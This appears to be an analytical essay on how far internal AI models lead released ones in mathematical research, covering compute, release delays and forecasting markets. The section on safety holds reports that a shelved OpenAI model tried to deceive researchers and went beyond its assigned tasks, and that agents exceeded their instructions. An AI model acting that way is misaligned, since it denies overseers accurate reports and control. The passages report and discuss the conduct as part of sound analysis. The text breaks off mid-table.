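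In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao objected to unreported failures and to announcements that leave out costs, the amount of human guidance, and how much of a solution already existed in the literature. Epoch AI adds that such demonstrations rarely test different models on the same problems, so they cannot show when a model first became capable of a result.

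*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the average computation per result and the number of attempts for its October release, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs. The zeta function and Hodge results did not follow the standard procedure, so the average is little help in estimating how much computation the most celebrated theorem in the release required.

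Selection can make the internal lead look larger than it is. Suppose an internal model solves 2% of a certain type of problem and a released model solves 1%. A company that tries its internal model on 500 problems can expect ten successes, enough for a major announcement. A mathematician who tries the released model on three problems will see no success 97% of the time, and will conclude that it is useless for research. The public record would then contain ten theorems from the internal model and none from the released one, even though the internal model's success rate is only twice as high.

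It can also hide part of the lead, because a company may have solved problems that it has not announced. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* disclosed that the company's internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, but the papers did not come out until two weeks later. The rise from more than 100 to 372 in that time is hard to interpret. The model was still in training in September and may have improved, or OpenAI may have given it more problems.

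A fair test would run the latest released models on all 4,000 of OpenAI's problems, including those the internal model failed to solve, with the same prompts and amount of computation. For the 372 problems whose solutions are now public, it would also have to keep the published papers out of the models' training data and searches, which gets harder with every new model.

### Results without the model

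Mathematicians disagree about how significant these results are, partly because they have the papers but not the model. Leech and colleagues wonder whether 6 October was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. They report that the release solves 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the zeta function theorem an intermediate result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). Others saw little originality in its method. According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing techniques work together.

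Checking the papers is a large task. The zeta function proof is 199 pages long. More than half of the 372 families had no complete Lean proof at release, and OpenAI warned that some of those could have issues. Constantin reports that one mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that anyone had checked all the results properly, while the company's advisers called the release a beginning, not a completion.

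A mathematician using a released model can ask it why a step is there or request another proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof with a barely readable written explanation, so they worked through it step by step to produce a version other researchers could follow. Readers of OpenAI's papers can ask a released model to explain an argument, but that model has no access to the ideas the internal model tried and abandoned.

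People have still built on the results, because they needed only the theorems and proofs to do so. OpenAI lists five papers that followed the unit distance disproof, including one by Bloom and three colleagues showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes has raised a different worry, that mathematicians who use released models may be helping the company that competes with them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Tao warned, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that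 mathematicians may now have reason to stop sharing promising research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

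## Does the internal lead come from a better model or from more computation?

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by running about 10,000 agents at once on a model that nobody outside the company could use. An outsider with enough money can run thousands of agents on a released model, but can't buy access to an unreleased one. The more of OpenAI's lead that came from the extra computation, the more of it such an outsider could close.

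### How computation raises a score without new training

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. A tester can increase it without changing the model, for example by letting the model reason for longer. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham reports that GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% with a limit of 1 million. It had hit the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the gain was probably luck.

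Tools help too. Over 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved a Tier 4 problem partly by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

Several copies of a model can also work on a problem together. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that told the model to divide its work among as many as 64 agents. Combining many agents' work is known to reduce false proofs and invented references.

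The simplest method is to try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try would have a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 tries, and a 64% chance in 20.

In practice the gains are much smaller. Burnham did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and counted the problems it solved at least once.

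| Runs | Expected if every problem had a 29% chance | Actually solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 8 | 94% | 43% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 45% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | 46% |

The formula fails here because GPT-5 could solve some problems almost every time and others almost never. Burnham picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and it solved none of them.

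Copies of a model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so a failed try is evidence that the next one will fail too. One mathematician who wrote a Tier 4 problem thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). More tries won't help if every copy makes that assumption. GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern in Epoch AI's tests on open Erdős problems. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others.

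Burnham's rough model of a hard problem shows how a better AI model can succeed with far fewer attempts. Suppose a solution has ten steps and an AI model gets each one right half the time. Only one attempt in 1,024 will succeed, and the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts, so it needs only two for at least an even chance. If the solution has 40 steps, the better model needs 47 attempts and the weaker one needs hundreds of billions.

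If each step is checked before the next begins, a mistake means redoing one step, not the whole attempt. The weaker model would then need an average of only 80 tries at individual steps to complete all 40. Agents that share and check partial results can therefore achieve far more than the same number working separately, although many steps in a real proof are hard to check on their own.

### Why did o3 score 25% in December and 10% in April?

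When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no model then on sale had reached 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had used "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI reported that the released model scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

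Epoch AI suggested that the results might differ because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, used more test-time compute or tested the model on different problems. The December result may have come from an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The different problem set can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all the earlier problems, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the new ones, it would still have scored about 16%.

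A stronger scaffold is a plausible explanation, because o3-mini, a smaller model, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% (*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*). Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python, so access to the tool doesn't explain the difference.

The best evidence that test-time compute explains the lead is in OpenAI's December results, which also included a lower score for o3 that BusinessGhana notes was in line with Epoch AI's 10%. If the internal version of o3 scored about 10% with ordinary settings and over 25% with aggressive test-time compute, the settings explain most of the gap.

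OpenAI told ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, that the released o3 was also a different model from the December preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released model could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers could not get as much test-time compute as the preview had used.

These changes may have mattered more on ARC-AGI than on FrontierMath. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% on the puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting, more than 20 points below the preview's lower score. But OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles and had not directly trained the released model on them, so the drop doesn't reflect a difference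 in general ability alone.

The o3 case also shows that a lag can look too short when it is measured to a product's release date. OpenAI released o3 just under four months after announcing it, but the released model did not reach the announced score. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 25% in Epoch AI's usual scaffold, so customers may have waited up to seven and a half months for the level announced in December, although the two tests used different problems.

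### Newer models broke the ceiling on repeated attempts

In October 2025, Burnham also estimated how many problems the models of the time could solve with repeated attempts. All the runs Epoch AI had collected from different models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. He estimated that more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add at most seven percentage points and allowed another six for all the other models, for a ceiling of 70%. He assumed that up to 10% of the problems were unsolvable because of errors, which left about 20% beyond the models' abilities.

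Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Part of that rise came from the June 2026 correction to the test, which affected far more than the 10% of problems Burnham had allowed for. The old errors probably made the 2025 models' ceiling look lower than it was.

Tier 4 gives cleaner evidence that newer models could do more, because the comparison predates the correction. All earlier runs of all models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in a single run, including four that no model had solved before.

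GPT-5.2 Pro also uses a lot of computation, so not all of this gain came from training. Epoch AI's tests of its successor, GPT-5.4, show roughly how much the Pro setting adds. One run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4, the same share that ten runs of the ordinary model, at its highest reasoning setting, solved between them. The ten runs also needed an answer key to identify the correct answers, and a mathematician working on a new problem would not have one.

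### The case that released models already had the ability

Burnham argued in August 2025 that the internal systems that won olympiad gold that summer showed little new ability. He thought they mainly made reliable use of abilities that earlier models already had.

Burnham started from difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. The five problems that the internal systems solved were all rated 25 or lower, and the one they failed was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and its AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Burnham also read the new proofs and found that most followed the obvious approach, but he was impressed that none of the five had a logical gap when the systems had submitted one attempt at each.

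Deep Think and AlphaProof were not on sale at the time, so their results don't show what customers could do. Outside researchers' gold-level result with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a scaffold is more relevant. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits OpenAI's result partly to general techniques for scaling test-time compute.

The argument is weakest where it treats reliability as a small advance. In Burnham's own step-by-step model, a modest improvement at each step can determine whether a long proof is possible. Olympiad proofs are short enough that repeated attempts make up for a less reliable model, but research proofs can be much longer.

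### Does the argument hold for the results of 2026?

It holds well for the first famous result of the year. After OpenAI's internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy, to find the disproof too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes Ma's hints as slight. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, then asked for several profound ideas and had it develop one of them.

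Knowing that a disproof exists is still a large advantage when most experts expect the conjecture to be true. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model made such discoveries easier. OpenAI (2026) says its model found the proof without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies, while being tested on a collection of Erdős problems.

Released models also reproduced much of what an internal version of Astra achieved in August. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable and had solutions to five within 24 hours. He said he used a generic prompt and no internet access, and took care not to leak information about the solutions. thezvi reports that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol also proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. That brings the total to six of the ten.

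The ten results needed little computation. OpenAI put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, although Willison (2026) understood the figure as the cost of each result. Either way, a mathematician with a modest grant could have paid for one result. The figure excludes the cost of attempting the problems Astra failed to solve, and Alpöge knew which problems were solvable.

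OpenAI's later results used vastly different amounts of computation.

| Result | Model | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | Internal version of Astra | About $2,000 in total at Sol's prices, without failures |
| Two Erdős conjectures, in Epoch AI's benchmark run | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | About $20,000, with failures |
| Five Erdős conjectures, in all of Epoch AI's attempts | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | Over $220,000, with failures |
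| Average result in the October release | Astra's internal successor | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Breakdown of the unforced Euler equations | Astra's internal successor | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | Astra's internal successor | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens |

The October results are harder to explain by computation alone. An individual subscriber can get three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, so the typical result did not require computation available only to OpenAI. The model or the choice of problems must have mattered more.

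Epoch AI's Erdős problems help separate the effect of a better model from that of more computation, because Astra and its internal successor worked on some of the same conjectures. Astra resolved five of the 68. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 as solved, many of them by the proofs OpenAI had released that month. So up to 12 conjectures that Astra had failed to resolve were solved within two months, even though Epoch AI had given Astra up to 72 hours on each in the benchmark run.

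This is the best available evidence that the newer internal model was better and didn't just have more computation. It isn't conclusive because Astra had to write a complete Lean proof and could consult only papers from 2022 or earlier, and because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation its model needed for these conjectures, which may have been much more than the average.

Astra might also have solved some of these 12 conjectures with more tries. If its 172 failures were spread evenly, about 37 were on these conjectures. That is consistent with a success rate as high as 8% per try, which would give it a better than even chance of solving one of them in nine tries. At a success rate of 0.5%, it would need 139. A failed attempt in the benchmark run cost about $550, so an even chance at one conjecture would cost about $5,000 at the higher rate and $76,000 at the lower, and no amount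 would be enough if Astra could not solve the problem at all.

Navier–Stokes required far more computation. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

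The agents worked together on Navier–Stokes, exchanging 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups. During the run, OpenAI also replaced the model with a version that had received more training. More computation, better coordination and a better model all contributed. Nobody has published a similar run with a released model, so the result is little help in judging how much each one mattered.

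### What could a well-funded outsider buy?

Spending more on a released model mostly makes it more reliable on problems it can already solve some of the time. That would have eliminated much of OpenAI's lead in the spring and summer of 2026, including its lead on the unit distance disproof and at least six of Astra's ten results. Knowing which problems to try was harder. An outsider could imitate OpenAI's October search by trying 4,000 problems at Epoch AI's limit of $300 each, for up to $1.2 million. A company or a large foundation could afford that, but few mathematics departments could.

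The lead of Astra's successor would be much harder to match with more computation. On open problems selected by OpenAI, the successor solved nearly three times as many as Astra did at its best. Repeating GPT-5's attempts 32 times raised its FrontierMath score by a factor of only 1.6. Epoch AI raised Astra's total on the Erdős problems by a factor of 2.5, from two to five, but spent eleven times as much. More computation might close part of the gap, but it would quickly become expensive, and solving the hardest problems would probably still require the internal model.

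An outsider with $6.5 million could buy as many tokens from GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. They would also have to build the system that coordinates the agents, and the model may make too many mistakes to complete such a long proof.

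## Why are models held back, and is the delay growing?

A developer trains a new model, lets staff use it, tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, gives a few outsiders access and finally releases it to ordinary customers. Developers publish the dates of only some of these stages.

The date of general release is always public, and the start of limited access usually is. Developers normally publish safety results on release day, in a document called a system card, but seldom say when testing began and ended. It is hardest to find out when training ended and when staff began using the model. Outsiders can therefore work out the timing of the last few weeks of the process fairly well, but have to guess at the rest.

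The stages also overlap. OpenAI, for example, used its Navier–Stokes model while still training it. "The end of training" can also mean either the end of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, or the end of the later training that teaches it to reason through long problems, much of it by trial and error with rewards. A model that has only been pretrained may be far worse at mathematics than the version customers eventually get.

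### GPT-4 and o1

Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI said at the time that it had spent six months making the model safer and better at following users' intentions, so most of the delay went into further work on the model.

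The wait for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is usually given as ten months, from November 2023, when the press first reported on a method called Q*, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for that long, but their only evidence is that Q* existed in November. Press reports at the time described a system that could solve school-level mathematics problems, and o1 could do much more than that. OpenAI must have spent some of the ten months building the model, so ten months is an upper limit on how long it held back a finished one.

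### Safety holds in 2026

Anthropic published an unusually detailed timeline for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable, and Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. This was the company's first such check. Staff use began on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

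On 7 April Anthropic announced it was giving the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity only, so it remained unavailable for mathematics. The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with added safeguards. That was 105 days after staff use began, 42 of them before the April announcement and 63 after.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls it the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer at first kept from the public entirely. That claim depends on what counts as withholding, since OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before selling it. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it did not know what harm cheap machine-written text might do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

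OpenAI's Astra ran into the same problem that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. A model at that level can find new security flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards before release for a model at the lower "High" level, and during development as well for a Critical one. Astra went on sale two days after the confirmation. Safeguard work probably accounts for part of the 33 days between Astra's ten mathematical results and its release, but outsiders can't tell how much.

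OpenAI cancelled its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

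OpenAI soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If GPT-6.2 is at least as good at mathematics as the shelved model, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, the decision delayed mathematicians' access to a model that good by two to six weeks.

OpenAI has since made such checks routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Researchers keep a new model in an isolated computing environment. Staff may use it only after alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended. Their use is then closely monitored. Release requires further protection against misuse. The company reviews a model before each move to wider use, and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

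A hold can widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether it delays release or training. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, staff kept their access to better models while the public waited, so the gap grew. OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after agents had exceeded their instructions. A pause like that delays the next internal model, which gives released models time to catch up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would narrow the gap if it slowed training more than release.

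Developers held these models back for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and mathematicians had to wait because a model that proves theorems can also break into computers. A developer can sometimes separate the two abilities, as with Fable 5, by blocking dangerous requests and leaving the rest of the model available. That approach works less well for a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions could do so while working on a proof.

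### Government holds

The US government intervened twice in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that complying required it to switch off both models for every customer. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

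The release lag ended when Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, so it does not include the 19-day shutdown that had made the model unavailable to subscribers by 13 June.

On 26 June, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the US government had asked it to. The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026) reports that only a small group of vetted partners got the model at first, and that OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first leading US model to go through such a process.

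These delays were short, but they could become routine. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI opposes making government previews a permanent requirement, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. A full 30-day review would nearly double Astra's 33-day lag if it began only when everything else was ready, but it would add little if it took place during the company's own checks.

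### Commercial reasons and cost

Companies announce when they hold a model back for safety but have little reason to announce when they do it for profit, so the public record probably understates commercial motives. The best-known case of commercial secrecy is OpenAI's silence about o1 before its release. Other companies built reasoning models within months of that release, so each month of secrecy protected OpenAI's lead. Companies also have a commercial reason to delay release because rivals can train on a released model's outputs.

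AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes a stronger motive for holding models back. A model that speeds up AI research helps its developer build the next model, a benefit beyond subscription revenue. Selling access would give competitors the same help. The article warns that the gap between internal and public models could widen, and that companies may never release some important systems.

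Cost more often leads developers to release a weaker version than to delay release. Google's olympiad system and OpenAI's o3 both reached customers fairly soon, but in versions that used less computation on each problem. Ordinary customers waited months longer for the announced level of performance.

### Is inside access worth 2.5 months?

Buck Shlegeris, the Redwood post's main author, tried to estimate how much insiders know that outsiders do not. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that showed what he would know as an outsider some number of months later. He guessed he would be indifferent between the two if the crystal ball looked about 2.5 months ahead.

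He reached the figure by judgement, after considering three kinds of inside knowledge. He thought the most important was knowing how companies train models to behave safely and how their leaders respond to problems. Early knowledge of what new models can do came second, and technical secrets about algorithms and model design came last. The AI company employees he asked gave a similar median answer, but he did not run a proper survey and was unsure of his conclusion.

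Two features of the comparison lower the number. Shlegeris already hears industry rumours and often talks to company researchers, so a job at a company would teach him less than it would teach most people. An employee also learns mainly about one company, while the crystal ball covers the whole industry.

The 2.5 months refers to when people learn about a model, which can be long before they can use it, so it doesn't estimate the release lag or how far ahead internal models are. Outsiders heard about the Navier–Stokes proof three days after OpenAI's model found it, but three months later they still could not use the model. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results 42 days after staff started using it, and the public waited another 63 days for Fable 5.

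Buck and Anders thought that companies had started releasing models fairly quickly after training and testing them. They expected insiders' advantage to grow again if one company pulled clearly ahead. The post still describes Mythos as unreleased, so it predates Fable 5 and the government holds of June.

### Competition or a secure lead

Shlegeris argues that competition has shortened delays. OpenAI had a large lead when it finished GPT-4 and could wait seven months to release it, but by 2026 a company that waited that long would have lost customers to its rivals. Events that year support his argument. OpenAI and Anthropic released refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

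A company with a secure lead would feel less of this pressure. It could use its best model to speed up its own research, sell an older one that still beat competitors' models, and take as long as it liked over safety tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has such a lead, because the evidence would be a model they haven't seen.

Official reviews also affect this competition. If every US developer has to wait 30 days, none falls behind another by waiting. But Chinese developers would not face the same review, so a long one would give them time to catch up with the models Americans can buy. That gives both the companies and the government a reason to keep reviews short.

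### The same delay can hide a bigger gap

The gap in ability is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the delay:

gap in points ≈ points gained per year × delay in years

Before reasoning models, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year, so GPT-4's seven-month delay corresponds to a gap of 3.5 points. The record has since risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a three-month delay produces the same gap. The 105 days between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 correspond to about four points. By this rough measure, the public was further behind in the spring of 2026 than in the winter before GPT-4's release, although the delay was half as long.

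If a developer speeds up but holds each model back for just as long, the public falls further behind. For example, a developer that finishes a better model every four months and holds each one for three is one model ahead of the public for three months out of every four, and level with it for the fourth. If it starts finishing a better model every month and still holds each for three, it is always three models ahead. A developer that doubles its pace has to halve its delay to keep the gap in ability from growing.

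How much this matters depends on whether progress is still speeding up. The index rose at a nearly constant rate from September 2024 to September 2026, so a fixed delay produced a fixed gap on that scale. But if internal models have started to improve faster, the index would not show it until those models were released.

### Do the dates show a trend?

| Model | Starting date | General release | Time between |
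|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | First reports of the method, November 2023 | September 2024, as o1-preview | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use, 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 105 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited access, 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
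| GPT-6 Astra | Announcement of ten results, 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 33 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Shelved | None |

Much of the apparent fall in delays down the table, from most of a year to a few weeks, arises because the delay is measured from a different stage in almost every row. GPT-5.6's 13 days cover only the last stage, and OpenAI had obviously built and tested the model before 26 June.

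The time from a model's announcement to its release is easier to compare. It was almost nine months for the full version of GPT-2, 117 days for o3, 63 for Mythos Preview and 33 for Astra. The Navier–Stokes model breaks this downward trend, since it was still unreleased on 5 December, 88 days after its announcement. But this measure misses the delay for any model that a company kept quiet about until release day. GPT-4 would score zero, because OpenAI announced and released it on the same day.

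The delay in months probably shrank between 2023 and the summer of 2026, mainly because of competition, and there is no good evidence that it has grown since. The new safety and government holds with known dates delayed public release by only weeks. The case that the delay is growing again rests almost entirely on one unreleased OpenAI model. If OpenAI has not released that model or an equally good one by early April 2027, the wait will have matched GPT-4's seven months, even though it is counted from a finished proof and GPT-4's from the end of pretraining.

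## How does wording about access change the answer to a forecast?

In July 2025, before any company had announced an olympiad result, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gave an AI a 45% chance of winning gold by the end of the year. That market was called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The price was only 12% on *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which counted only models that their developers had released, or described in detail in a paper, before the contest began. The 12% is a rough figure because nine people had traded on that question, against about 2,900 on the other. But it had to be lower than the 45%, because almost anything that satisfied the narrower question would also satisfy the broader one.

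The probability of a "yes" on a forecasting question can depend heavily on whether its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer, count internal, released or only open-weight models. In an invented example, forecasters expect an internal model to reach a certain score around month 10, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of four months. Month 12 is half a standard deviation after the expected date, so an internal model has a 69% chance of reaching the score by then. If the rules require a released model, and released models follow four months later, the expected date is month 14 and the chance by month 12 falls to 31%. If the rules require an open-weight model, and those take another six months, the expected date is month 20 and the chance is about 2%.

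| Deadline | Any model, including internal | Publicly released model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | 31% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Month 12 | 69% | 31% | 2% |
| Month 16 | 93% | 69% | 16% |
| Month 20 | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| Month 24 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 84% |

The wording matters most when the deadline falls near the dates when internal and public models are expected to reach the threshold. If the deadline is far enough before or after those dates, every version of the question has the same answer. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No, and almost certainly would have under any access rule, because the best scores were far below 85%.

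The example treats both lags as known exactly, which understates the small chances. If each lag has a standard deviation of three months, and the lags and the internal date vary independently, the month-12 chances become 34% for a released model and 9% for an open-weight one. A forecaster who is unsure of the open-weight lag should therefore be wary of answering 2%.

### One olympiad, several answers

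In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both known for their work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the probability of a gold at the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and gave Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. The prediction covered any AI that existed before the contest it attempted.

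Yudkowsky's forecast took most of its terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems that write proofs in Lean. The contest's rules require the AI to be open-source and public before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he was predicting the technical capability, regardless of who had access to it.

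Dropping the open-source condition decided who won. Christiano proposed scoring his disagreement with Yudkowsky in bits, by comparing the probabilities each had given to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had (log₂(16/8) = 1). If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13). No known open-source system released before the 2025 contest won gold there. Under the original rule, Christiano would therefore have gained the eighth of a bit, though Yudkowsky might have given a lower probability for that version.

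Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano said he would accept a credible public announcement of success, even if the developer released nothing. The system had to exist by 15 July and solve enough problems completely to earn gold, taking no more than four and a half hours on each day's paper. He expected companies to mark their own proofs and would accept their marks if they looked defensible. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, but if a hundred companies each made one attempt, a single success would count.

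Manifold's market on the bet was above 80% in early 2025, according to an earlier copy of its page, and had fallen to 45% by July. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement on 19 July. OpenAI and Google each reported five complete solutions, which appear to meet Christiano's terms. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which also had no access condition, resolved Yes for mathematics that month.

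A question that required outside access got the opposite answer ten days after OpenAI's announcement. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) defined access leniently. The public had to know about the model, and credible evidence had to show that people outside the company had run it and produced the solutions. Outside safety testers counted as such people, but an internal tool such as Google's AlphaProof did not qualify. Lovre, the user who wrote the question, resolved it No on 29 July, citing MathArena's finding that no released model came close to gold.

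One trader objected that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had already got gold-level proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on sale before the contest. Lovre replied that Huang and Yang had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Lovre's objection is serious because people who write prompts after the solutions are public can pass on information without meaning to. It also weakens the case for a release lag of only two days, because that case depends on Huang and Yang's pipeline. Lovre offered to refund Yes bettors twice their winnings if the same prompts and models reached gold or near-gold on the 2026 problems.

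Metaculus, a site that combines people's probability estimates without betting, asked for dates instead. In December 2024, the median answer to *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was November 2025. By March 2025, when 21 people had answered, it was 1 December 2025. By October 2025, after internal models had achieved gold, the median was 7 July 2026.

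In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was July 2026. It had moved to 7 April 2026 by February 2025 and to 15 August 2026 by October 2025. Neither question had resolved by then.

Although the news made traders almost certain about "any AI", the other two dates were later in October than they had been in the spring. Forecasters had just seen a contest pass without a qualifying public model, and many probably assumed that none would qualify until the next contest. The 2026 olympiad took place from 10 to 20 July, close to both medians.

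| Question | Access condition | Before the July 2025 results | Afterwards |
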